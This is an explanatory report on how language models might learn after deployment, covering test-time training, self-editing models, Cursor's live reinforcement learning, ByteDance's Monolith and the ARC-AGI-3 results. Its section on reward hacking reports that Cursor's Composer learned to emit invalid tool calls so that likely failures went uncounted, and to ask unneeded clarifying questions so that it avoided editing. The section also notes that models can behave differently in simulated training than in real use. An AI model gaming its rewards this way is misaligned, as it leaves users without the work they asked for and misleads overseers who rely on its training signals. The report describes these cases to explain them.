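Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, treat a long input as training material. Their method, TTT-E2E, restricts attention to the most recent 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens of input, the model takes a training step based on how well it predicted them:

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient over the last 1,000 tokens

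η is the step size. Text that has left the attention window can still affect later predictions through the updated weights. The updates change only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and only in the last quarter of the network. Each of the updated blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

Ordinary pretraining prepares a model to predict well with fixed weights, not to learn well from such updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate the updates during pretraining. The model updates itself as it reads a training text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's starting weights so that it predicts well with these updates. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

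The largest TTT-E2E model had three billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, it predicted text better than a similar model with full attention and processed the input 2.7 times as fast. The computation per token rises with input length under full attention but stays constant under TTT-E2E. For long enough inputs, learning in real time can therefore take less computation than using full attention with fixed weights.

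The extra computation comes earlier, in pretraining. Because the algorithm has to calculate gradients of gradients, training on 8,000-token texts, about the length used in most pretraining, took 3.4 times as long as training the model with full attention. Tandon and colleagues suggest starting from an ordinary model that is already trained, so that only a small part of the training would need the slower procedure.

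TTT-E2E retains the gist of a text much better than its details. When the researchers hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, the model with full attention found it 99% of the time, while TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. A negotiating agent with such a memory might learn how a supplier bargains but forget the price they agreed on. Some of TTT-E2E's advantage in prediction also appears before the first update, so that part can't come from learning during use. Tandon and colleagues think the starting weights do better because later updates will adapt them to what follows, so they only have to suit the text at hand.

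TTT-E2E also discards its changes, because it starts each new text with the same weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) counts test-time training as a form of in-context learning for this reason. A developer could save the changed weights, but in a version with 760 million weights, 88 million of them (nearly 12%) changed during use. The same share of a trillion-weight model would take up about 230 gigabytes per user, compared with 2 gigabytes for the adapter.

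Later work has made such updates easier to add to existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) turns part of the MLP layers into fast weights and reports better results from a four-billion-weight model on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) calculates the changes for a prompt with a direct formula instead of a series of gradient steps before the model answers.

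Saka tested models with up to 27 billion weights, without preparing them for updates. In models with ordinary attention, gradient updates reduced the prediction error on books by 5 to 8%. When Saka froze the smallest of these models and gave it 32,000 tokens of a book instead of the last 2,000, the error barely fell. The updates improved the 27-billion-weight model by less than 1%, because most of its attention layers are of a newer type that already keeps a small memory and revises it with every token.

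The updates helped the models with vocabulary and style but not with finding information. On questions about 4,000-token texts, the 27-billion-weight model answered 87% correctly with the full text in its input and 40% with only the last 2,000 tokens. After its weights were updated on the full text, it answered 38% correctly.

### Models that write their own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method meant to change a model in ways that last after a text is no longer in its context. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of statements that follow from the passage. It then trains an adapter on these statements and answers questions without seeing the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write better ones.

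The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights.

| Training material for a single passage | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

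The form of the material mattered more than the amount of compute used to produce it. When the researchers asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways, it reached 49.4%, more than SEAL achieved with its lists of statements. Reinforcement learning then raised the rewriting result to 55.6%.

SEAL also improved a model with one billion weights on coloured-grid puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. But the test used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had chosen ones that the model could solve with the right training settings.

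Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of reinforcement learning with 750 such tests took about six hours on two H100s, or nearly a minute of chip time per test. If a passage and its statements have 1,000 tokens and the model goes over them ten times, the 4N rule predicts less than a second for the training. Most of the remaining time must go to other work, such as answering the test questions, or be lost because such a small job uses the chips inefficiently. The rule can therefore greatly underestimate the time needed for small updates.

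SEAL depends on test questions with known answers, which the researchers took from an existing data set. They suggest that a model could write its own questions while it still has the passage. As the model learned eight passages in a row, it also gradually forgot earlier ones, though its accuracy on them did not collapse.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a follow-up from January 2026, uses Qwen3-8B, which is only slightly larger. Saka tried a simpler form of lasting update at a larger scale, training the 27-billion-weight model directly on 100 facts. The model answered 78% of rephrased questions correctly when they had the same layout as the training text, but only 30% in the normal chat format. With the fact in its prompt, it answered 80% correctly in the chat format.

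Saka had more success with rules. A model first judged a set of examples with the rule in its prompt, and an adapter then learned to make the same judgements without it. On new cases, models with eight and nine billion weights did almost as well with the adapter as with the rule in the prompt. The rules were artificial, concerned groups of three whole numbers, and were much simpler than anything a buyer has to learn.

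### Weights that change at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues observe that attention in a standard language model responds to every new token, while the MLP layers stay fixed after training. Nested Learning fills the gap between these extremes with a chain of MLP blocks, each updating at its own interval. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every hundred thousand. When a fast block overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it, and in some versions of the design that knowledge can later return to the fast block.

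Behrouz and colleagues argue that this needn't be slow, because only the blocks whose interval has just ended have to change, and the chip can process the tokens within an interval in parallel. Serving many users would be harder. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that nearly all the weights of Hope, the model architecture built on this idea, can change during a session, so batching loses more efficiency than it does with methods that update only a small part of the network.

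According to the essay, the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. In a more practical experiment, researchers put the multi-speed blocks into an existing Llama model with eight billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. By the 6N rule, this training took 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 500 hours on one chip. The model then had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little written material, one after the other. With in-context learning alone, it lost much of its ability in the first language after learning the second. With three update speeds, it handled each language almost as well as when it learned that language alone. Models with standard attention were still better than Hope at retrieving details from their input.

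This is the most encouraging result on forgetting among the three methods, but it comes from a series of only two languages. The models are also tiny by commercial standards. Even the largest TTT-E2E model took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, by the 6N rule and excluding the extra work of meta-learning. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 170,000 times larger.

### Which limit comes first

A single firm could afford the arithmetic needed for real-time learning. The ten passes over a million tokens of experience and four million tokens of practice cost about 21 dollars at 2 dollars per chip-hour. The firm would also have enough memory if it used an adapter. A service with a billion users could not keep a full private copy of the model for each one, because the copies would take too much storage and the service could no longer batch requests from different users. Giving every user an adapter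 looks feasible if people use the service lightly and the system chooses carefully what to learn from. Arithmetic becomes the main limit when everyone produces a million tokens a day or needs many rounds of reinforcement learning.

The negotiating agent will probably run short of feedback before it runs short of compute. Suppose it completes twenty negotiations a month, each with 10,000 tokens of records. One pass over all of them takes two and a half minutes of chip time, and a hundred passes take about four hours. But the firm has only twenty outcomes to learn from, and it doesn't know how the suppliers would have reacted to different offers.

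In one of Saka's experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 69% on a multiple-choice test about court rulings. Training an adapter on the model's own answers did not help (65.5%), but training one on 1,024 examples with correct answers raised the score to 77.5%. Computing power did not hold the model back here, because Saka's whole study took about 19 hours of chip time. In law, someone with the right knowledge has to provide the correct answers, and in a negotiation there may not be one.

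The next obstacle is forgetting, which gets worse as the number of updates grows. SEAL's accuracy on earlier passages declined within a series of eight updates, and an agent that updated every night would go through about 250 in a working year. Replay and careful step sizes may keep the forgetting small, but the experiments described here used far fewer updates than that.

Compute is therefore a good explanation for why suppliers don't maintain a private frontier model for every consumer, but a poor one for why the firm's agent doesn't get a new adapter each night. If the firm had a realistic simulation, more chips would let the agent practise more. Without one, the agent would have to learn much more from each negotiation.

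## Models updated every few hours

Some companies change the weights of a shared model several times a day. Their systems are the most direct test of premise 2, that weights change only in development cycles.

### From code suggestions to a coding agent

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, the model handled over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained the model by reinforcement learning on the suggestions people accepted and rejected. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. At that rate, the model would have handled about 25 to 33 million requests between updates.

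They illustrate the scoring with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it shows only suggestions with more than a one-in-four chance of being accepted. Using a more complicated version of this rule, Cursor trained a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the new model mostly just showed them fewer suggestions they didn't want.

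Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of the model, called a checkpoint.
2. It collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
3. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
4. The training algorithm calculates from these rewards how to adjust all the weights.
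5. The new version goes through a set of automatic tests that check whether it has become worse at anything important.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts again.

All this takes about five hours, so premise 2 is false if a development cycle means months of work that end in a new named version.

Arithmetic probably takes up little of the five hours. Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026, uses about 30 billion weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, training it once on 5 billion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 15 minutes on 10,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano says that the company has tens of thousands of chips and that those used for live training are idle for long periods.

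Cursor's training pauses between updates because the method needs data from the version of the model it is about to change. It estimates how to improve that version from what the model did and how users responded. After an update, the old sessions show the behaviour of a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version and wait for people to use it. The frequent releases are therefore partly a requirement of the training method, and they don't mean that the model learns a lot each time.

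### How much Composer improved

In an A/B test, Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With live training, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before users got a response fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, the number of users or how many updates it took. If the percentages are relative and 100 in every 1,000 responses had previously led to a dissatisfied follow-up, live training would prevent about three of those 100.

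Ordinary development seems to have produced a larger improvement. Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* reports that Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 on Cursor's own benchmark and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The comparison is rough, because a benchmark score and a complaint rate measure different things. Composer 2 also has a different history. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of further training, continued pretraining and then reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from Kimi. By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute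 as Kimi's.

Cassano doesn't think live training could replace this work, because people won't use a bad model long enough to provide the feedback that would make it good. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for the training, calls live training the "cherry on top".

Developers also get more information from each task in simulation. They can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and reinforce whatever the better attempts have in common. A user normally sees only one attempt, and if it succeeds, the developer can't easily tell whether the model did well or the task was easy. Simulation also lets the model try unusual approaches that could disrupt a user's work in live use, at the risk of wasting some compute.

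### Reward hacking with real users

A model can learn to get high rewards without doing what the rewards are meant to encourage. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Cursor's engineers found two cases of it in Composer.

The first concerned tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to produce an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. The engineers fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

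In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a bad score by not writing any code. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

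Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to discover, because real users object when a model cheats, while in a simulation cheating only produces a higher score. Users' objections help only if they reach the people or software that set the reward. In both of Cursor's cases, the reward did not account for something users would have disliked, and engineers had to correct it.

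Frequent updates replace weeks of testing with a quick check, which leaves less time to find faults before release. If a fault took a week to notice, a model updated every five hours could go through 33 more updates in that time. Automatic tests before each release help catch sudden failures, but a slow decline in the model's editing might be too small to detect between one version and the next.

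Reward hacking also occurs in simulated training. According to The Indian Express, Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor and warned that this had made reward hacking more of a problem. Cassano adds that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in the simulation.

### Recommendations that change by the minute

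Recommender systems, which choose the videos or advertisements people see, can update even faster. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built one that updates some of its weights about once a minute (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022, *Monolith*).

Most of Monolith's weights are in embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual users, videos and other items. The remaining weights, called dense weights, belong to a neural network that combines these lists to predict, for example, whether someone will click on an advertisement. When a user clicks, the software matches the click with a record of what the user saw and passes both to the training machines, which adjust the weights and send the changed embeddings to the machines that serve users. The dense weights change much more slowly, so ByteDance sends them once a day, when few people are using the service, such as at midnight.

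Sending only what has changed makes frequent updates practical. If 100,000 embeddings change in a minute, each with 1,024 numbers of four bytes, the system transfers about 400 megabytes, while the complete model usually takes up several terabytes.

The ByteDance researchers tested how much fresh weights help, using a week of public advertising data. They trained a model on the first five days and compared its predictions for the last two days with and without further updates. The scores below are the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen advertisement that was clicked above one that wasn't.

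| Time between updates | Without updates | With updates | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.42% | 79.66% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.44% | 79.78% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.43% | 79.80% | 0.37 |

Updating every five hours provided about two-thirds of the gain from updating every half hour. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, the same kind of score improved by 14 to 18% on each of seven days. This effect is far larger, but Liu and colleagues don't say how old the comparison model's weights were.

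Monolith can adapt to individuals because it gives users their own embeddings. Each embedding is four kilobytes, about 500,000 times smaller than the two-gigabyte adapter described earlier, so a service can store one for each of millions of people. But an embedding can record only what helps the system predict that person's behaviour, such as a new interest in cycling videos. It couldn't hold the procedure for approving a refund. Monolith also doesn't keep embeddings for users and items that have appeared only a few times, because it can't learn useful ones from so little data.

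The paper describes the system as it was in 2022, and ByteDance may have changed the schedule since. But it shows that updating weights within minutes was practical in a large commercial product well before Cursor's experiments with Composer.

### What one update can teach

How fast a system adapts depends on how often its weights change and on how much it learns each time. Suppose a programmer at the firm corrects Composer because all refunds in its software have to go through a particular function. The correction and its context might take up 1,000 of the 5 billion tokens in the next update, or one in five million. Programmers at other companies will correct other things, and some of their rules may contradict this one. Five hours later, Composer has new weights but almost certainly doesn't know the firm's rule. A colleague would probably have learned it from one correction, and so would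 an agent that saved a note.

Live training suits habits that most users want the model to have, such as making fewer pointless suggestions. Its rewards are noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches of interactions to make progress. They were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. A large software company might produce enough sessions for its own version, but a firm with three programmers probably wouldn't.

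A model could learn more from each session if training used what people wrote as well as whether they were satisfied. An accepted or rejected suggestion provides at most one bit of information, while "refunds go through the payments module" specifies what to change. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a method in which the model uses the user's follow-up message to work out how it would have answered had it seen that message first. Training then moves its original behaviour towards the better answer. On real conversations from a public collection, this improved how well the model followed instructions without making it worse at other things. Cursor used a related method in the simulated training of Composer 2.5. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point, and the model learned from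 how the reminder changed its response.

Even a written correction can be hard to turn into a lasting change. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may imply several changes that apply in different situations, or give no reliable reason for any lasting change. "Make it shorter" could refer to this email, all emails or everything the model writes. A colleague might ask which one the person meant, but a system that trains on stored conversations has to guess.

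*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a complete loop of this kind for research. The model works in the user's environment, and the system extracts lessons from records of that work. A central server then trains the lessons into the model's weights, and the updated model goes back to the user to collect new records. This could make each update more informative, but the loop still needs a new round of experience before the next update.

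### The large developers

No frontier developer appears to have announced live updates to a general-purpose model by late November 2026. Anthropic keeps the weights behind each model name fixed, which rules out live updates to its named models. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, seems closest because it acquired Cursor, which has a live training loop. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but that training took place before the model's release in July. In May, Cursor was also working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much compute, so having a live training loop evidently hadn't made large conventional training runs unnecessary.

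The large developers have instead released new versions more often, and here too the number of updates is a poor measure of how much each one improves the model. In September 2026, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Anthropic had released a flagship model every 46 days in the first half of the year and every 26 days so far in the second. The time between entirely new flagships had hardly changed at Anthropic or OpenAI, because many of the releases were cheaper or repackaged versions of existing models.

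### When feedback takes hours or days

Composer's short cycle also depends on the kind of work it does. Most sessions are short, and a user usually responds within an hour of a suggested edit. Let F be the time until this feedback arrives and U the time needed for everything else, including training, tests and release. If every update needs feedback on the latest version, the number of updates in a week of 168 hours is

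168 / (F + U)

If each Composer update took one hour of feedback and four hours of other work, there would be about 34 updates a week. If unlimited compute reduced the other work to zero hours, there could be 168. But if feedback took a day and the other work still took four hours, there would be six updates a week, and unlimited compute would raise this only to seven.

A developer can avoid some of the waiting by training on feedback about older versions. Dzhulgakov says that this lowers training quality by a few per cent in Cursor's simulations, but that the benefit of keeping the chips busy outweighs the loss. Simulated sessions last only minutes, however, so the model has changed little by the time the results arrive. If feedback took a day and a new version came out every five hours, the feedback would be about a model roughly five versions old. Jackson and colleagues avoid such data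 in live training because it makes learning harder and increases the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

Monolith has the same delay when someone sees a product and buys it several days later. The system stores a record on disk of what the person saw, then creates the training example when the purchase data arrives. The updated embedding can reach the serving machines within about a minute, but it reflects what the person saw several days earlier.

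In the podcast, Cassano says that Cursor was trying to shorten the interval between updates while it looked for stable training settings, but would have to lengthen it again as Composer took on longer tasks. An agent that works alone for several hours gets fewer responses from users. Each response may be more informative, because the user can judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. But it is also harder to learn from, because it doesn't show which of the agent's many steps caused the success or failure.

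A supplier might take a month to accept or reject an offer from the negotiating agent. If each update had to wait for the results of the latest version's negotiations, the agent could be updated at most twelve times a year, however many chips the firm bought.

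## How fast people learn, and how to compare them with AI systems

A human buyer would also have to wait a month for the supplier's answer. The buyer may learn more from it than the agent does, but that alone doesn't make premise 4 true. Learning takes time, experience and computation, and whether people or AI systems learn more efficiently depends on which of these we measure.

Suppose a new buyer negotiates twenty times a month and becomes good at the job after 60 negotiations. A developer trains an agent on the records of ten firms that each negotiate at the same rate, and the agent reaches the same standard after 600. Both take three months, although the buyer needs only a tenth as much experience.

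The result also depends on when we start measuring learning time. Like the teenager learning to drive, a worker who grasps a new rule within an hour draws on many years of earlier learning. It is fairer to compare an educated adult with a trained model when both face something new.

### Words heard and tokens read

People need far less experience than models do in training. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, this comes to

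2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

by the age of eighteen, which Patel rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of a leading model at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens are 50,000 times as much as those 200 million words, and 100 trillion are 500,000 times as much.

Patel writes for Dwarkesh Podcast that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training. He rounds up to reach that figure, which would require a training set of 200 trillion tokens, at the upper end of his own range. He also counts each word as one token, although many words take two or more, so the real gap is a little smaller.

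A more serious problem is that the two learners end up with different skills. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. After 200 million words, an adult speaks one or two languages well and may not yet have learned a trade. A leading model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages. The two totals don't show how much text a model would need to learn only what the adult knows. The figure of a millionth compares only how much each learner takes in, and it probably overstates the difference in sample efficiency.

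The difference remains large even after the model's general training. According to Patel, developers hire hundreds of experts to write sample solutions and marking schemes for each skill they want to add. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model can attempt each one hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning. He also points out that people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work with robots after millions of hours of recorded demonstrations.

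A common objection is that evolution trained the human brain long before birth. Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain the results of such training. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes (in a compact encoding, it takes up less than one), while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution could have supplied a good method of learning, but people must acquire most of their knowledge during their lives.

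Others object that children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel accepts that this could raise a childhood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. He doubts that this extra data matters much, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as others. Their example shows that people can do without any one of these senses, but everyone grows up with at least one of them.

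### Would a bigger model need less text?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is large. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel puts a leading model at roughly 5 trillion weights. More chips might therefore make up for poor sample efficiency by allowing bigger models. A standard formula for the prediction error suggests that they can't:

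L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and researchers fit A, B, α and β to measurements. When a developer divides its compute between N and D in the best way, the term for model size is β/α times as large as the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no size term. For the same total error, its data term could therefore be 1 + β/α times as large, and it would need less data by a factor of

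(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the constants from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), an infinitely large model would reduce the amount of text needed by a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. If the gap between models and people is 50,000-fold, an infinitely large model would still need almost 6,000 times as much text as a person.

The formula describes the training methods researchers used to fit it, so a better method could have different constants. But the formula weakens the idea that people's advantage comes from AI developers having too little compute. Developers can't get human sample efficiency just by building larger models of the same kind.

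### When wasteful learning is affordable

A developer needs to train a model only once. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 700 million chip-hours, which cost 1.4 billion dollars at 2 dollars an hour. That is 28 cents per session if the model serves 5 billion user sessions. Patel therefore accepts that poor sample efficiency in training may not matter if the finished model learns well within a session.

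It matters more when experience is scarce or impossible to repeat. Patel's example is computer use, such as ordering goods from a website. Models have improved at computer use much more slowly than at programming, even though software can easily check whether an order went through. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program to repair, but Amazon would notice and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, but this currently takes a lot of human labour.

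A learner can also replace experience with computation. According to Patel, EfficientZero, an AI system that plays Atari video games, would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours to practise an unfamiliar game. For every step in the real game, the system plays dozens of simulated games. It needs less real experience than the novice, but much more if we count the simulated games. The method works because the system can learn to predict an Atari game quite accurately, but a supplier's behaviour is harder to predict.

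### A lifetime of computation

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, compares people and AI systems by the computation they use. He puts a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expects training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon, so one run would equal

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If an AI system could learn as much from each experience as the best human learners do, with no more computation than a brain uses, it could go through thousands of lifetimes of learning in one training run. Greenblatt concludes that it would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. Since large training runs haven't produced such a system, systems trained with current methods must either learn less from each experience than people do or need more computation to learn as much.

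The argument doesn't establish why AI systems learn more slowly than people. Developers may lack a good enough method, in which case premise 3 is wrong that compute is the cause. Or a suitable method may exist but need, say, a thousand times as much computation per experience as a brain, in which case compute could be the obstacle.

By these estimates, brains do more computation per word than models do in training. A brain that does 3 × 10²³ FLOP over a lifetime and takes in 200 million words does 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100 trillion tokens uses 10¹³ FLOP per token, 150 times less. People may learn more from each word partly because their brains do more computation on it, as EfficientZero does on each step of a game. But much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with language, so the true ratio for language could be far lower.

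The lifetime estimate is the weakest part. Spread over thirty years, it comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, slightly less than a single H100 at 40% utilisation. Nobody can measure this rate directly, because a brain doesn't perform arithmetic on decimal numbers, so one has to guess how many such operations would reproduce what it does. If each of its 100 trillion synapses passes on one signal per second, and each signal takes three operations to reproduce, we get Greenblatt's figure. If each signal takes a thousand operations, thirty years come to about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the large run equals only ten lifetimes. A system with that much learning would still be formidable, though a small team of experts has about as much between them.

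The system would also need something to learn from. At 200 million words each, 3,300 lifetimes come to 660 billion words, far less than developers already collect. But developers don't have 3,300 lifetimes of practical experience in which someone tries things and sees the results.

Greenblatt thinks people learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. But people learn more from each adjustment than AI systems do, and they are better at judging their own work. A model that trains on its own judgements may therefore end up reward hacking. He regards both weaknesses as matters of degree and expects developers to reduce them.

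### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how educated adults and trained models learn something new. It consists of 135 small video games by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, which describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

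The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the typical successful human completes a level in h actions and an AI system needs a actions, the system scores

(h / a)²

for that level, with a limited bonus for beating the human figure. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. Reasoning between moves is free, so the score measures experience and ignores both time and computation.

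The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, including many that the foundation later dropped. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes and the median successful one 8.1. People completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation calls the games "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each one.

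People's progress was uneven. In a game called ft09, four out of ten players completed all six levels and two did not complete even the first. In another, cd82, two of the eleven players never got past the second level, but most of the other nine finished the game. Figuring out how a game works seems to be the main difficulty, and players who manage it can often complete the remaining levels.

The human figure h is the median among people who completed the level and excludes everyone who got stuck, so a score of 100% is well above what an average person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the estimate fits the foundation's own completion rate.

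### From half a per cent to 99.9

AI systems' scores rose from almost zero to nearly perfect within six months. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores in September. All four scores in the table are for games that the foundation does not publish.

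| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Later models can hardly improve on 99.9%, though they could still do better on the standard harness. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's closest competitor to Astra, had no published result when Astra came out.

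A score of 30% can mean that a model completes every level with 1.8 times as many actions as people, or that it plays as efficiently as people but gets through less than a third of the material. ARC Prize finds that leading models are closer to the second pattern, and mostly play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could finish.

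The early scores may have understated how well models could learn. In an experiment described in *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The text versions only approximated the originals, because some of the puzzles depend on spatial relations. Still, the model's low score was probably due in part to the grid format rather than a general inability to discover rules.

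### What the two harnesses show

Both tests used the same Astra weights, but the software around them kept different information between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, using OpenAI's own features, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. In July, OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

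Memory made more difference to Astra than reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

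The standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, since people remember their plans between moves. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Patel's figure of a millionth is therefore weak evidence of how fast a finished model learns. Developers may need tens of thousands of childhoods' worth of text to produce a model, but the model can then learn a new game from less experience than a person needs.

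People cost far less than Astra. Running Astra on the 55 games cost 18,817 dollars, or about 340 dollars per game. The human players cost about 13 dollars per attempt, plus 5 dollars for each success. ARC Prize also priced the energy their brains used as if it were electricity and got less than a tenth of a cent per game. ARC Prize compares elapsed time only between the two harnesses, so we can't say whether Astra was quicker than the eight minutes a successful person typically took.

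The games may not have been entirely new to Astra. The foundation believes that developers' training data covered its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. In one test, a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's usual number code for colours, although nobody had given it the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps the test games private and different from the public ones. This makes such preparation harder, but it doesn't rule out that a developer trained a model on thousands of similar games.

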